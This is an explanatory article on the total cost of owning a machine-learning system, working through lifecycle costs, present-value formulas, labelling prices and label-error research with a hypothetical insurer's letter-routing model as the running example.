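# The total cost of owning a machine-learning system

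## What counts as the cost of owning a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system is software built around a model, a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The system's total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything an organisation spends on it from first planning to shutdown, including staff time. The term predates most commercial machine learning and comes from the accounting of office computers, where buyers learned that they could predict little about the total cost from the purchase price.

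### Where the idea comes from

The research firm Gartner developed the first TCO models in 1987, according to the UK government's *Total Cost of Ownership*, a 2011 checklist for departments choosing software. The checklist compares free software to a rescued puppy, which costs nothing to acquire but needs food, shelter and vaccinations for the rest of its life.

Gartner's best-known figure was $9,000 per user per year for a PC that cost $1,800. The Dutch trade magazine Computable repeated it in an interview with Gartner's Bill Kirwin around early 1998. Over three years, that comes to $27,000, fifteen times the price of the machine. *Calculating TCO properly is vital* (Brodkin, 2007) reported a much lower multiple from later Gartner research, about 4.5 times the combined price of hardware and software. Nearly half of a typical total came from ordinary users doing informal technical support,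 which hardly anyone budgeted for. Gartner's current definition, in *Total Cost of Ownership (TCO)*, still includes users' expenses, downtime, training and other lost productivity.

These multiples call for some caution. Strassmann (1997), in *The Real Costs of Personal Computers*, collected press figures for the yearly cost of a PC, ranging from $6,400 to $13,000. In 1991, as chief information officer of the US Department of Defense, he had commissioned a study of 32 PC networks, whose average cost per seat ranged from $3,500 to more than $60,000. He concluded that an average cost of ownership was a "meaningless abstraction", because the cost depends on how people work and how well they are managed. Gartner's revised model also calls for caution because twelve technology companies, including Microsoft, Intel and IBM, paid for the study behind it, and Kirwin told Computable that the sponsors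 were checking its algorithms.

The list of things to count is still valid, but a cost multiple from one organization is a poor forecast for another.

Staff costs have also tended to grow relative to equipment costs. USENIX's *Total Cost Ownership Hypothesis*, a 2002 slide by the computer scientist David Patterson, cites a comparison in which processors became 3,000 times faster between 1984 and 2001. Equipment gets cheaper while salaries rise, so Patterson supposed that people had come to account for most of the cost of ownership. This is less clear for machine learning, which can add a large computing bill to the wages.

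TCO measures only cost, not how well a system meets the need or how risky it is, as the UK government cautions. A buyer who chooses a cheap product that meets only part of the need will have to pay for another.

### One system from raw files to retirement

An insurer might want a model to sort customers' letters, emails and scanned forms, which clerks now read and forward to claims, billing or complaints. Analysing written language, as this model would, was the most common use of AI among EU businesses in 2025, at 11.8% of firms with ten or more employees, according to the Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

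The model itself will be a small part of what the insurer has to build. *Overview of Machine Learning Systems*, the opening chapter of an O'Reilly textbook by Chip Huyen, makes this point about working systems in general. *MLOps Spanning Whole Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight steps, from setting requirements to monitoring the deployed model, and the insurer pays for them in roughly that order. MLOps is the engineering work of deploying, monitoring and updating models.

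**Requirements and raw files.** Managers, lawyers and the heads of the receiving departments first agree what the model should do and how many mistakes they will accept. The owner pays for their time before anyone writes code. Staff then pull old documents out of the mail archive, scan the paper ones, remove duplicates and unreadable files, and convert the rest to one format. The costs are staff time, scanning and storage.

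**Labelling.** A label is the correct answer for an example, in this case the department that should have received the letter. The insurer may be able to get labels from its old forwarding records, but these will include the clerks' mistakes. Otherwise it must pay people to read and label the documents, write the instructions, and settle cases where two readers disagree.

**Training or fine-tuning.** Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning does the same to an already trained model, using further examples from the task at hand. Both need computing, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the heavy arithmetic in AI. Both also need specialists, who will probably run many trials and discard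 most of them, though the insurer still pays for the discarded ones.

**Testing.** The specialists test the model on labelled documents that they kept out of the training, and those labels cost as much as any others. People who know the business also have to judge how serious the errors are, since sending a complaint to billing by mistake may matter far more than sending a change of address there.

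**Integration.** Engineers connect the model to the mail system, the customer database and the access controls. Clerks learn a new procedure. Most of this cost comes from engineering wages and some weeks of slower work in the office.

**Inference.** The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from an input. The insurer runs inference every time a document arrives. It pays either for machine time or for tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language-model vendors use to measure usage. A firm that runs its own machines needs enough capacity for the busiest hour of the week rather than the average hour.

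Monitoring is a cost because a deployed model can fail within months even if nobody changes it. Changes in the world or in the incoming data can make it less accurate, which is called drift. O'Reilly's example is a model trained on 2008 data about which phone apps people download, then used to predict downloads at Christmas 2020. For the insurer, drift might come from a new product or a redesigned form that appears nowhere in the labelled examples. To catch drift, the insurer has to pay for some software and for someone to keep reading a sample of documents and comparing the model's choices with the correct ones.

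When accuracy has slipped too far, the insurer updates the system by gathering new documents and labels, then training and testing it again. It therefore pays for most of the earlier steps a second time, and also for technical debt, the maintenance work that quick solutions leave for later.

**Retirement.** The eight steps of Fang and colleagues end with the model still running, but IT accountants also count the cost of retiring a system. Chico State, a university in California, lists decommissioning, data migration and ending contracts in the guide for its own projects, *Calculating Total Cost of Ownership (TCO)*. The insurer must also pay legal fees when it decides what to do with the several years of customers' letters in its training files.

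### Four ways to divide the total

*One-off and recurring costs.* The insurer pays once to connect the model to its mail system and every month to run it. Labelling costs recur when the model is updated. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) present an economic model of language-model adoption whose one-off costs include changing workflows and roles, setting up software, and training employees. They spread the total over three years so that it can be compared with the running costs. They don't estimate the total because they think it varies too much between companies, so anyone who uses their equations has to supply it.

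Some costs are fixed, and others grow with use. The insurer would pay for its integration work even if it received no more mail, whereas its token bill rises with the amount of mail. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (Dhingra and Sood, 2023) counts building and improving models as fixed costs, and serving them and maintaining their accuracy as variable costs. It gives an example similar to the insurer's case, a company that extracts data from contracts and expands from one kind of contract to ten, and later to a thousand. More kinds of document mean more work for engineers even if the number of documents stays the same, so "use" has to include variety as well as volume. Some costs also rise in steps. A rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it handles three documents or its full capacity, and the first document beyond that capacity requires a second GPU.

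Volume is important because fixed costs are spread over every document the system processes, so the average cost per document falls as volume rises. The system's minimum viable scale is the volume at which that average falls to the cost of having clerks do the same job.

*Capital and operating costs.* Capital costs buy lasting assets, such as servers. Operating costs are continual payments for power, rent, wages and fees. A GPU is a capital cost if an insurer buys it and an operating cost if the insurer rents it by the hour. A one-off training course for clerks is not a capital cost in this sense, because it leaves the firm with nothing it can resell or depreciate. Casoria and colleagues use "capital" more loosely and include such courses, so comparing two studies requires checking what each counts as capital.

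*Costs on an invoice and costs in staff time.* Vendors send bills for tokens, GPUs and licences. Nobody sends a bill for the clerk who checks the model's answers. Casoria and colleagues put this work into an equation. Let $\tau$ be the minutes a person needs for a task without the model, $E$ the share of the model's answers that are right, $\eta$ the fraction of $\tau$ that a person still spends on prompting and checking when the answer is right, and $\beta$ the extra time, as a fraction of $\tau$, that a wrong answer wastes before the person redoes the whole task. The staff time that remains per task is

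$$E\,\eta\,\tau + (1-E)(1+\beta)\,\tau .$$

Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to read and route a complicated letter. A model routes nine letters in ten correctly, and the clerk takes 3 minutes to check each answer. When the answer is wrong, the clerk must then spend the full 10 minutes on the letter. The average time per letter is therefore 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4 minutes. At 1,000 letters a day, the insurer saves 100 hours of work a day but still pays for about 67, none of which appears on the vendor's invoice. This calculation assumes that the clerk catches every error, and any that slip through add a further cost.

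Staff time is also the cost that organisations record worst. Under the UK government's 2026 guidance, *Service Costing in Government*, departments should count both direct costs, which clearly belong to one service, and overheads, which several services share. The guidance says to expect gaps in the records wherever staff effort drives the cost, and suggests filling them by sampling, time recording or structured estimates.

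Its worked example, which uses made-up numbers, shows how large such a gap can be. A service handles 100,000 applications a year at a full cost of £2.1 million, or £21 each. Staff account for £1.2 million of that and the IT platform for £0.3 million. At 40 minutes per application, the work would need about 45 full-time people, but the payroll lists only 25 front-line staff. Either the timings are wrong or some of the work is done elsewhere. An insurer that wants to know how much a model would save has to settle the same question about its clerks before buying one.

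### Three routes, and who pays on each

An organisation can train its own model, adapt an existing one, or rent one through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model on the vendor's machines. Buying was already common before the current language models. In 2021, 53% of EU enterprises that used AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

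| Cost | Train one's own | Adapt an existing model | Rent through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Organisation | Model's developer | Vendor |
| Labels | Organisation, for training and testing | Organisation, usually fewer for training | Organisation, for testing |
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Organisation, as GPU time or a vendor's fee | Not needed |
| Machines for inference | Organisation | Organisation, or a vendor that hosts the adapted model | Vendor |
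| Integration and staff training | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Checking and redoing answers | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Monitoring for drift | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| New versions | Organisation | Organisation repeats the fine-tuning | Vendor builds them, organisation tests them |
| Retirement | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation, apart from the machines |

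An insurer that trains its own model bears every cost in the table. This may still be affordable, since a model that only chooses among three departments can be small. But the insurer has to hire people who know how to build one, and keep them. Dhingra and Sood point out that in a young company, often only a few engineers know much of how a system works and they haven't documented it, so the company loses that knowledge when they resign.

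An organisation that adapts an existing model leaves the original training to somebody else. It usually starts with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. (It can also run such a model unchanged, and then it pays for machines but not for fine-tuning.) Alternatively, it can upload examples to a vendor's fine-tuning service, which keeps the resulting model on the vendor's hardware. The vendor may then charge separately for hosting. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025), an analysis of programmers' questions on a help forum, describes developers who switch off their fine-tuned models when idle to avoid hourly charges.

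Renting a model through an API shifts the most costs to the vendor. The vendor trains the model, buys or leases the GPUs, replaces broken ones and bears the risk that they sit idle. It recovers these costs through its prices, so the customer still pays for them, but in proportion to use and with almost nothing up front. In Casoria and colleagues' equations, the infrastructure term is zero for an API customer, and the token term is zero for a firm that runs the model on rented GPUs. The staff-time term applies to both. If the two models are equally accurate and their output is equally quick to check, the insurer's clerks spend the same 67 hours a day on the letters under either arrangement.

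## How is the whole cost calculated?

The owner of a machine-learning system pays for it over several years, and a bill due in year five is less of a burden than the same bill due today. Accountants convert each payment to its present value, the amount the owner would need to invest now to cover it when it comes due, before adding the payments up.

### Present value

A company that owes $100 a year from now can put $95.24 in an account at 5% interest and have exactly $100 when the bill arrives. The present value of the bill is $95.24. If the bill is due in two years, the money has longer to grow and $90.70 is enough. In general, a cost $C$ due in $t$ years has a present value of

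$$\frac{C}{(1+d)^t},$$

where $d$ is the discount rate, here 0.05.

Discounting matters most when two options spread their costs differently over time. Suppose a server costs $100,000 to buy, or $22,000 a year to rent for five years, with the rent due at the start of each year. The rent adds up to $110,000, which is $10,000 more than the purchase price. But at a 5% discount rate, the present value of the rent is $100,011, so the two options cost almost the same, leaving aside power, repairs and resale.

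### The formula

Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 working paper from MIT, give a formula for the lifetime cost of an image-recognition system. They wanted to compare that cost with the wages of people doing the same work, and found that most such tasks weren't worth automating for a single firm. In slightly simplified notation, the cost is

$$C_{\text{imp}} + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}} + \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\left[\frac{C_{\text{maint}} + K\,C_{\text{redata}}}{(1+d)^t} + \frac{C_{\text{run}} + K\,C_{\text{retrain}}}{\big((1+d)(1+m)\big)^t}\right].$$

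The three terms in front of the sum are what the owner pays before the system starts work:

- $C_{\text{imp}}$ is implementation, the cost of the engineers who build the system and install it.
- $C_{\text{data}}$ is the number of labelled examples multiplied by the cost of each. The number comes from a separate equation, which links it to the accuracy that the task demands.
- $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computing for fine-tuning an existing model: GPU-hours at full speed, multiplied by the hourly price and divided by utilisation. At 85% utilisation, a paid hour does only 51 minutes of useful work.

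The sum covers the $L$ years the system runs. Svanberg and colleagues set $L$ at five, the lifespan that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assigns to custom software. Every year the owner pays $C_{\text{maint}}$ for engineers to maintain the system and $C_{\text{run}}$ for inference. The owner also retrains the model $K$ times a year to correct for drift, and each round costs $C_{\text{redata}}$ for data and $C_{\text{retrain}}$ for computing. In the paper's base case, the owner retrains once a year, in a round about as large as the original training.

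The two fractions have different denominators because computing gets cheaper over time, while the formula holds the price of engineers and labels constant. The discount rate of 5% is a conservative estimate of the real return on shares. "Real" means after inflation, so anyone using the formula should enter future wages at today's prices. For computing, $m$ is 0.22, meant to represent a price that falls 22% a year, but dividing by 1.22 gives a fall of about 18% (1/1.22 ≈ 0.82). This hardly affects the result, because computing is a small part of the total.

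### Five years with the paper's numbers

Svanberg and colleagues put implementation at $1,765,000, for a six-month project, and maintenance at $242,840 a year. They count years from zero, so the first year's maintenance is not discounted. The present value of maintenance falls to $231,276 for the second year and $199,785 for the fifth, and the five-year total is about $1.10 million. Adding implementation brings the whole cost to about $2.87 million, of which maintenance is 38%.

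Without discounting, the total would be $2.98 million. Doubling the discount rate to 10% would reduce it only to $2.78 million, so the exact rate is probably not worth a long debate for a system like this.

The length of the system's life has a much larger effect. If the owner scraps the system after two years, the engineering costs $2.24 million, or $1.12 million a year. Over ten years, the engineering costs $3.73 million, or $0.37 million a year, and maintenance is more than half the total.

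Svanberg and colleagues also calculate a "bare-bones" case, in which the firm gets its data and computing free and needs only a small engineering team. This might happen if an existing model fits the task or nearly does. Implementation then costs $165,000 and maintenance $122,840 a year, for a five-year total of about $0.72 million, 77% of which is maintenance. The bare-bones case reduces the cost of implementation by 91% but the cost of maintenance by only 49%.

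These totals cover only engineering. *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the other terms. A firm wants a model that sorts images into two classes with 96.5% accuracy. It has 51,000 labelled images and has to buy another 149,000 at about 63 cents each, which costs $93,423. Training the cheapest suitable model costs $9,611. The table puts these amounts into the formula, with one retraining a year and the assumption that the system does the work of ten full-time employees.

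| Item | Present value over five years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | $1,765,000 | 51% |
| Maintenance | $1,104,000 | 32% |
| First set of data | $93,000 | 3% |
| Data for retraining | $425,000 | 12% |
| First training | $10,000 | 0.3% |
| Computing for retraining | $31,000 | 0.9% |
| Running the model | $26,000 | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **$3,454,000** | |

Data is a small part of the initial cost, but the firm buys it again every year. If the firm retrained the system every two months instead of every year, the total would rise to about $5.7 million, and data would account for 46% of it. This assumes the firm collects a complete new set of images each time, which many firms could avoid. Still, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later model by some of the same researchers, uses six retrainings a year as its standard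 assumption.

### Why running the model costs so little here

The computing needed to do the ten employees' work costs only $8,000 in the first year, or $800 per employee. Svanberg and colleagues assume that replacing one hour of human work takes one GPU-hour. A GPU-hour costs $0.34, so at 85% utilisation an hour of useful computing costs $0.40. A full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), which comes to $800 at that rate.

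They regard this as an upper bound. They estimate that the GPU could classify about 50 million images in an hour, or almost 14,000 a second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, it would need only a small fraction of an hour to classify the pictures an employee looks at in an hour. Lower utilisation would raise the cost, but not by enough to matter. At 40%, the rate Li and colleagues use for training, the cost would rise from $800 to $1,700.

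On these assumptions, a system would have to replace about 300 full-time employees before its annual computing cost matched its annual maintenance cost. This estimate depends on the kind of model, because an image classifier does a small, fixed amount of arithmetic to return a category, while a language model may process many pages and generate several more before it answers.

### How far to trust it

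The formula is sound, and an organisation can use it with its own numbers. The paper's numbers are much less reliable, especially the engineering costs, which make up 83% of the total in the table.

Both of the main engineering figures come from a case study of one IBM project, which forecast demand from past data and didn't involve images. Most of the implementation cost was for IBM's own engineers, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the research, though nothing suggests that this biased the numbers. Li and colleagues adjust the same case for rising wages and restate it in 2024 dollars, at $2,144,475 plus $295,123 a year, which comes to $3,486,090 over five years. They still use the GPU-hour price of $0.34 that Svanberg and colleagues took from Amazon's price list in April 2023.

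Other projects have cost far less. IBM Institute for Business Value's *How to create business value with AI*, based on interviews about more than 35 projects, describes how Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, built a model to find defects in stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. The company split the problem into narrower tasks and fine-tuned free, open-source models on a fairly small set of images, with a budget of roughly $50,000. Svanberg and colleagues tested how their results would change if engineering cost a fifth as much, but a fifth of their implementation figure is still $353,000, seven times Boston Scientific's budget. The two amounts may not cover the same things, since a project budget can leave out the salaries of existing staff.

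Computing can also cost more than staff. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) reports on a team at Purdue University, most of them undergraduates, who rebuilt seven published image-recognition models for Google. The work cost about $105,000, or $15,000 a model. Wages came to $40,000 and computing to $65,000, or 62% of the total, compared with about 2% in the table above. Student wages are low, and Google's engineers supervised the team every week, apparently at no charge to the project. The team also didn't have to fit the models into a business, which accounts for much of an ordinary firm's implementation spending.

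The training term is also hard to estimate. Thompson and colleagues price one arithmetic operation at $3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the GPU price and speed in Svanberg and colleagues' paper imply a figure about a million times lower. Their equation puts the cost of training on 200,000 images at roughly 24 cents. That must be too low, partly because the equation counts each of the model's parameters once per image, although networks of this kind apply many of their parameters many times per image. It also counts only one training run, whereas Li and colleagues allow for 1,000 rounds of trial and error before the first release and multiply the arithmetic by the number of pixels. Because these estimates differ so widely, a firm would do better to run a small trial, record the GPU-hours and scale them up.

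The formula covers only the cost of a project that works, but Thompson and colleagues write that many deep-learning projects fail because they overrun their budgets. If a firm abandons every second project after paying for implementation, it pays for two implementations for each system it keeps, and that system's five-year engineering total rises from $2.87 million to $4.63 million.

Li and colleagues' cost function also has no term for organisational change, although they acknowledge that firms often have to redesign their processes and retrain their managers before a system pays off. It has no term for legal compliance either. Thompson and colleagues treat testing as cheap compared with training, but recommend a larger allowance where regulators demand extensive tests. The formula also omits retirement, so switching the system off in year five adds nothing to the calculated cost.

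For many offices, the formula's most serious omission is the time staff spend checking the model's answers. Svanberg and colleagues assume that the system is as accurate as the workers it replaces and that nobody has to check it. But the insurer's clerks still spent a total of about 67 hours a day on the letters after the model arrived. At an assumed $30 an hour and 250 working days a year, that time costs $500,000 a year. Over five years, its present value is $2.27 million, nearly as much as the whole engineering bill.

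### Changing the formula for a rented language model

An organisation that rents a language model through an API in 2026 can keep the structure but needs different terms. One way to write its cost is

$$C_{\text{imp}} + C_{\text{test}} + \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\frac{C_{\text{maint}} + R\,C_{\text{test}} + N_t\,q_t\,p_t + H_t}{(1+d)^t}.$$

Here $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of testing the model on the organisation's own labelled examples, and $R$ is how many times a year the organisation repeats the test. $N_t$ is the number of tasks in year $t$, $q_t$ the tokens per task, $p_t$ the average price of a token, and $H_t$ the cost of staff time spent on checking.

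**Training and data costs fall.** The vendor does the training, so the customer needs labelled examples mainly for testing. Svanberg and colleagues expected data to be cheaper for language than for images in any case, because firms already hold large stores of emails and customer chats. Retraining costs also largely disappear, and the cost of repeated testing replaces them in the formula.

Language models probably reduce the cost of implementation but don't eliminate it. *Beyond AI Exposure* noted that language models carry over from one setting to another better than image models do, but argued that many firms would still need to fine-tune them on particular products. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, researchers who worked on the cost formula argue more broadly that general systems need a lot of costly customisation before firms can use them. A firm can now often skip the fine-tuning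 by including its product list and rules in every request, which saves money at the start but adds tokens to every task. The bare-bones figures may be a better guess for such a project than the $1,765,000, though none of these figures comes from a language-model project.

Li and colleagues point out that customers of a shared model split the fixed costs, while the cost of inference keeps rising with total use. The shortcut of one GPU-hour per human hour no longer works, because the bill depends on how much text the model reads and writes. The bill also may not follow the 22% annual fall in computing costs, because the vendor decides how much of its savings to pass on, and the customer may switch to a more expensive model or give the model longer tasks.

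At 1,000 letters a day, the insurer would process about 250,000 a year. Its token bill would exceed the bare-bones maintenance cost of $122,840 a year if tokens cost more than 49 cents per letter on average. Sorting a short letter into one of three departments should cost much less than that. The cost might not be so low if the model also had to read the customer's whole file, look up the policy and draft a reply.

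## What does it cost to prepare and label training data?

A labelled example may cost almost nothing if an organisation already has it in a database, about ten cents if people have to tag a photograph, and more than $100 if lawyers have to read a contract. The total labelling cost is that price multiplied by the number of examples needed, which rises steeply with the accuracy the task demands. Data made up 15% of the total in the five-year example above, at 63 cents an image, but a project with harder labels can have a very different budget.

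### Why documents and images cost more than tables

A database table is nearly ready to use as training data. Each row is an example, each column has a name, and a simple program can detect a missing postcode or a birth date in the future. Often one column holds the correct answer, such as whether the insurer paid a claim.

Text, images, audio and scanned documents are unstructured data, meaning nothing in the file marks the facts a model needs. A scanned letter, for example, is stored as a grid of dots. Software has to turn the dots into text, somebody has to work out which customer wrote the letter, and a person usually has to read it to choose the correct label.

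Svanberg and colleagues priced data by asking workers, for each task, whether anyone records what the worker looks at and whether anyone records the outcome in a way that links the two. A hospital keeps both the X-ray and the diagnosis, so their method counts that data as free. A hairdresser records neither the client's head nor the haircut. Where data wasn't being recorded this way, workers rated how expensive it would be to start, and the researchers converted the ratings into prices, from half a cent for "very cheap" to $15.63 for "very expensive". The conversion is a rule of thumb, and they compared only its upper end with outside prices, for satellite images, X-rays and surveys.

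### From raw files to checked labels

The insurer has years of customers' letters, but its lawyers must first decide whether it may train a model on them. *Data Engineering*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning systems, notes that privacy rules affect consent, how long an organisation may keep data and whether it may send data abroad. A firm that settles these questions late may have to collect its data again.

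Some organisations start with no data. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI for fields such as health, farming and conservation. They found that 74% had collected data from scratch, and some had abandoned projects because of it.

The next step is to extract the text. Software reads scanned pages, and staff handle the handwriting, stamps and sideways pages it can't read. Audio usually needs a transcript. Cleaning then removes blank pages, unreadable files and attachments whose letters are missing.

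Duplicates are harder to find in documents than in tables, because two scans of the same form are different files. Missing a duplicate means paying to label the same document twice. If one copy ends up in the training data and the other in the test data, it also makes the model look better than it is. Personal data is also harder to find in documents. In a table, an engineer can delete the column of names, but a customer may mention an illness or a bank account anywhere in a letter. Software finds many of these mentions, but people have to look for the rest.

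Labelling can begin only after that, and it needs written instructions. The insurer's managers have to decide, for example, whether a letter that complains about a slow claim counts as a complaint or a claim. They then have to try the rules on a small batch and rewrite them where labellers disagree. If they change a rule halfway through, somebody has to go back over the finished labels.

For reliability, two or more people label each item without seeing each other's answers. A senior person settles disagreements or discards items that have no clear answer. An auditor then rereads a random sample of the accepted labels and sends back any bad batch.

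### The price of one usable label

These last steps give a simple formula:

$$\text{cost per usable label}=\frac{p\,k+r}{s}$$

Here $p$ is the price of one person's judgement, $k$ the number of people who label each item, $r$ the average cost per item of settling disagreements and auditing, and $s$ the share of items that pass. The formula divides by $s$ because the owner also pays for rejected items. It excludes costs incurred before labelling, such as legal work and writing the instructions.

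*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) gives $15 an hour as entry-level pay for simple image tagging. If a tag takes six seconds, it costs 2.5 cents, and having three people tag each image costs 7.5 cents. A checker on the same pay who spends 30 seconds on every tenth image adds 1.25 cents per image, bringing the total to 8.75 cents. If 90% of the images pass, a usable label costs 8.75 / 0.9 = 9.7 cents.

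Specialists' rates come from the job board AITraining.jobs, whose *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the median hourly pay that each platform advertised on 4 December 2026. The platform medians ran from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Svanberg and colleagues allow a doctor ten minutes to diagnose and label an X-ray, and the table uses an assumed 20 minutes for a short contract. In each specialist row, two people judge every item, a third settles one in five, and 95% of items pass. The same review steps and pass rate apply to the insurer's clerks, at the $30 an hour assumed earlier.

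| Item | Hourly pay | Price per judgement | Cost per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tag | $15 | $0.025 | $0.10 |
| Complicated letter, read by a clerk | $30 | $5.00 | $11.58 |
| X-ray, lowest-paying platform | $37 | $6.17 | $14.28 |
| X-ray, highest-paying platform | $180 | $30.00 | $69.47 |
| Contract, lowest-paying platform | $20 | $6.67 | $15.44 |
| Contract, highest-paying platform | $141 | $47.00 | $108.84 |

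At the highest rate, 10,000 X-ray labels cost about $695,000, while 10,000 image tags cost under $1,000. The cost of a label also depends heavily on the share that passes. If vague instructions meant that only half the contracts passed, the cost of the most expensive label in the table would rise from $109 to $207.

The rates are advertised pay, so they don't show what workers actually earn or what clients pay after the platform adds its margin. The cheapest platforms may also hire less qualified people, or people in poorer countries. Still, the rates in the table suggest that the usual allowances for specialist data are low. Svanberg and colleagues cap the cost of an example at $31.25, including the image, and their $17 X-ray label covers only one doctor's opinion. Labels produced by models can be far cheaper, but someone still has to check them.

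### How many labels a given accuracy takes

The number of examples comes from an equation that Thompson and colleagues fitted to data on image-recognition systems and Svanberg and colleagues reused with rounded coefficients. For a model that its owner fine-tunes from an existing one, the number of images is

$$n=10^{\,\frac{\log_{10}(1-a)\,+\,0.81\,-\,0.61c\,-\,0.62b}{-0.12}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy required, so $1-a$ is the error rate. The term $c$ measures how hard the task is, from near 0 for very easy tasks to about 1 for sorting images into 1,000 equally common classes. For two equally common classes it is about 0.1. The term $b$ is 0 if the model labels whole images and 1 if it has to outline objects pixel by pixel.

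The error rate is proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.12, so a small reduction in error requires a much larger increase in the number of images. Cutting the error by 10% takes 2.4 times as many images, and halving it takes $2^{1/0.12}$, or about 320, times as many. Doubling the number of images reduces the error by only 8%.

| Accuracy, two classes | Images | Cost at $0.63 each | Cost at $69.47 each |
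|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 124 | $78 | $8,600 |
| 95% | 40,000 | $25,000 | $2.8 million |
| 97.5% | 12.9 million | $8.2 million | $900 million |

More classes also need more data. Ten equally common classes take about 15 times as many images as two, at the same accuracy.

These numbers are too uncertain to put straight into a budget. With Thompson and colleagues' unrounded exponent of −0.123, the 320 becomes 280 and the 40,000 images in the table become 29,000. The statistical uncertainty is far larger than this rounding error. For a model trained from scratch, their best estimate is that halving the error takes 20,000 times the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 230 times to more than 10²³ times.

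They fitted the equation to 48 results from earlier research and eight from IBM's clients, then tested it on six more client results. One of those was the stent inspection at Boston Scientific, where a model trained on 61,000 images had an error rate of 1%. The equation predicted 4%, and by the same equation a 1% error rate would require about 5 billion images. In another test, a model got 45% of its answers wrong, far more than the equation predicted. The paper prints that prediction as 1%, but its equation gives about 10%, so the 1% may be a misprint.

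The evidence that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last is much stronger than the evidence for the exponent. An owner can measure this pattern by training the model on a tenth of the labels, then a third, then all of them, and plotting the error each time. If the curve has flattened, more labels of the same kind are probably a waste of money.

### Labels that are wrong

Even famous datasets contain many labeling mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick sketches, and was about 6% for ImageNet, a well-known set of photographs.

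The search for label errors had two stages. First, a model predicted the label of each example without having trained on it, and an algorithm flagged the examples where the prediction gave strong reason to doubt the existing label. Then five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. If fewer than three of the five supported the original label, it counted as an error. About half of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. The true error rate is probably higher than 3.3%, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag.

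Having workers check only the labels that an algorithm flags is cheaper than having them check every label. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so at five judgements per image, the workers made 27,200 judgements instead of 250,000. At 2.5 cents each, that is $680 instead of $6,250. Two of the three researchers worked at Cleanlab, which develops software for finding label errors, but the error count is based on the workers' votes, and anyone can inspect the examples online.

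Collecting more votes doesn't always settle a label. When workers checked film reviews labeled positive or negative, they rejected 725 of the labels, but in 552 of those cases no majority agreed on a different one. In such cases the money would be better spent on defining the categories more clearly than on a sixth vote.

Wrong labels in the test data can also lead an owner to buy the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, so they scored well on the mislabelled examples but did worse than smaller models on the same examples once people had corrected the labels. The overall rankings didn't change at the error rates they found, but on ImageNet, a small model would have overtaken a larger one from the same family if the share of mislabelled examples had been six percentage points higher. An office that takes its labels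 from old forwarding records could easily have that many errors, and would then pay more to run a slightly worse model. The test set is therefore the first place to spend money on checking labels, and it's usually much smaller than the training set.

### Faults that surface years later

When a machine-learning system gets bad data, it keeps running and gives worse answers, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message. Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a chain of problems that begins with poor data and causes harm later in a project. Of the 53 people they interviewed in 2020, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

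The most common cause, which 55% of respondents reported, was a mismatch between clean training data and real-world conditions. Models trained to detect eye disease on spotless images failed when real images contained specks of dust. A traffic-camera system stopped recognising violations when bad weather moved the cameras slightly. These faults took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and nearly always emerged after the system was in use.

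Another 43% had made decisions about data without knowing enough about the subject. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The rangers disputed its predictions, and most of the past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Poor documentation, which is inexpensive to prevent, affected 21%, and some of them had to throw away part or all of a dataset because nobody could tell what was in it.

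The 92% describes the study's interviewees, not machine learning in general. The Google researchers found them partly through personal contacts and asked them specifically about data, and most of the interviewees worked in fields where good records are scarce. The study doesn't give costs in money, but a firm that abandons a system because of faulty data also loses what it spent on implementation, which in the five-year example was about 19 times the cost of the first images.

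### From crowd workers to paid experts

Companies that build large language models have shifted toward paying for skilled labor. Gad Allon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* contrasts early data firms, which paid crowds in developing countries pennies per task, with Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits highly skilled Americans. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among Mercor's trainers.

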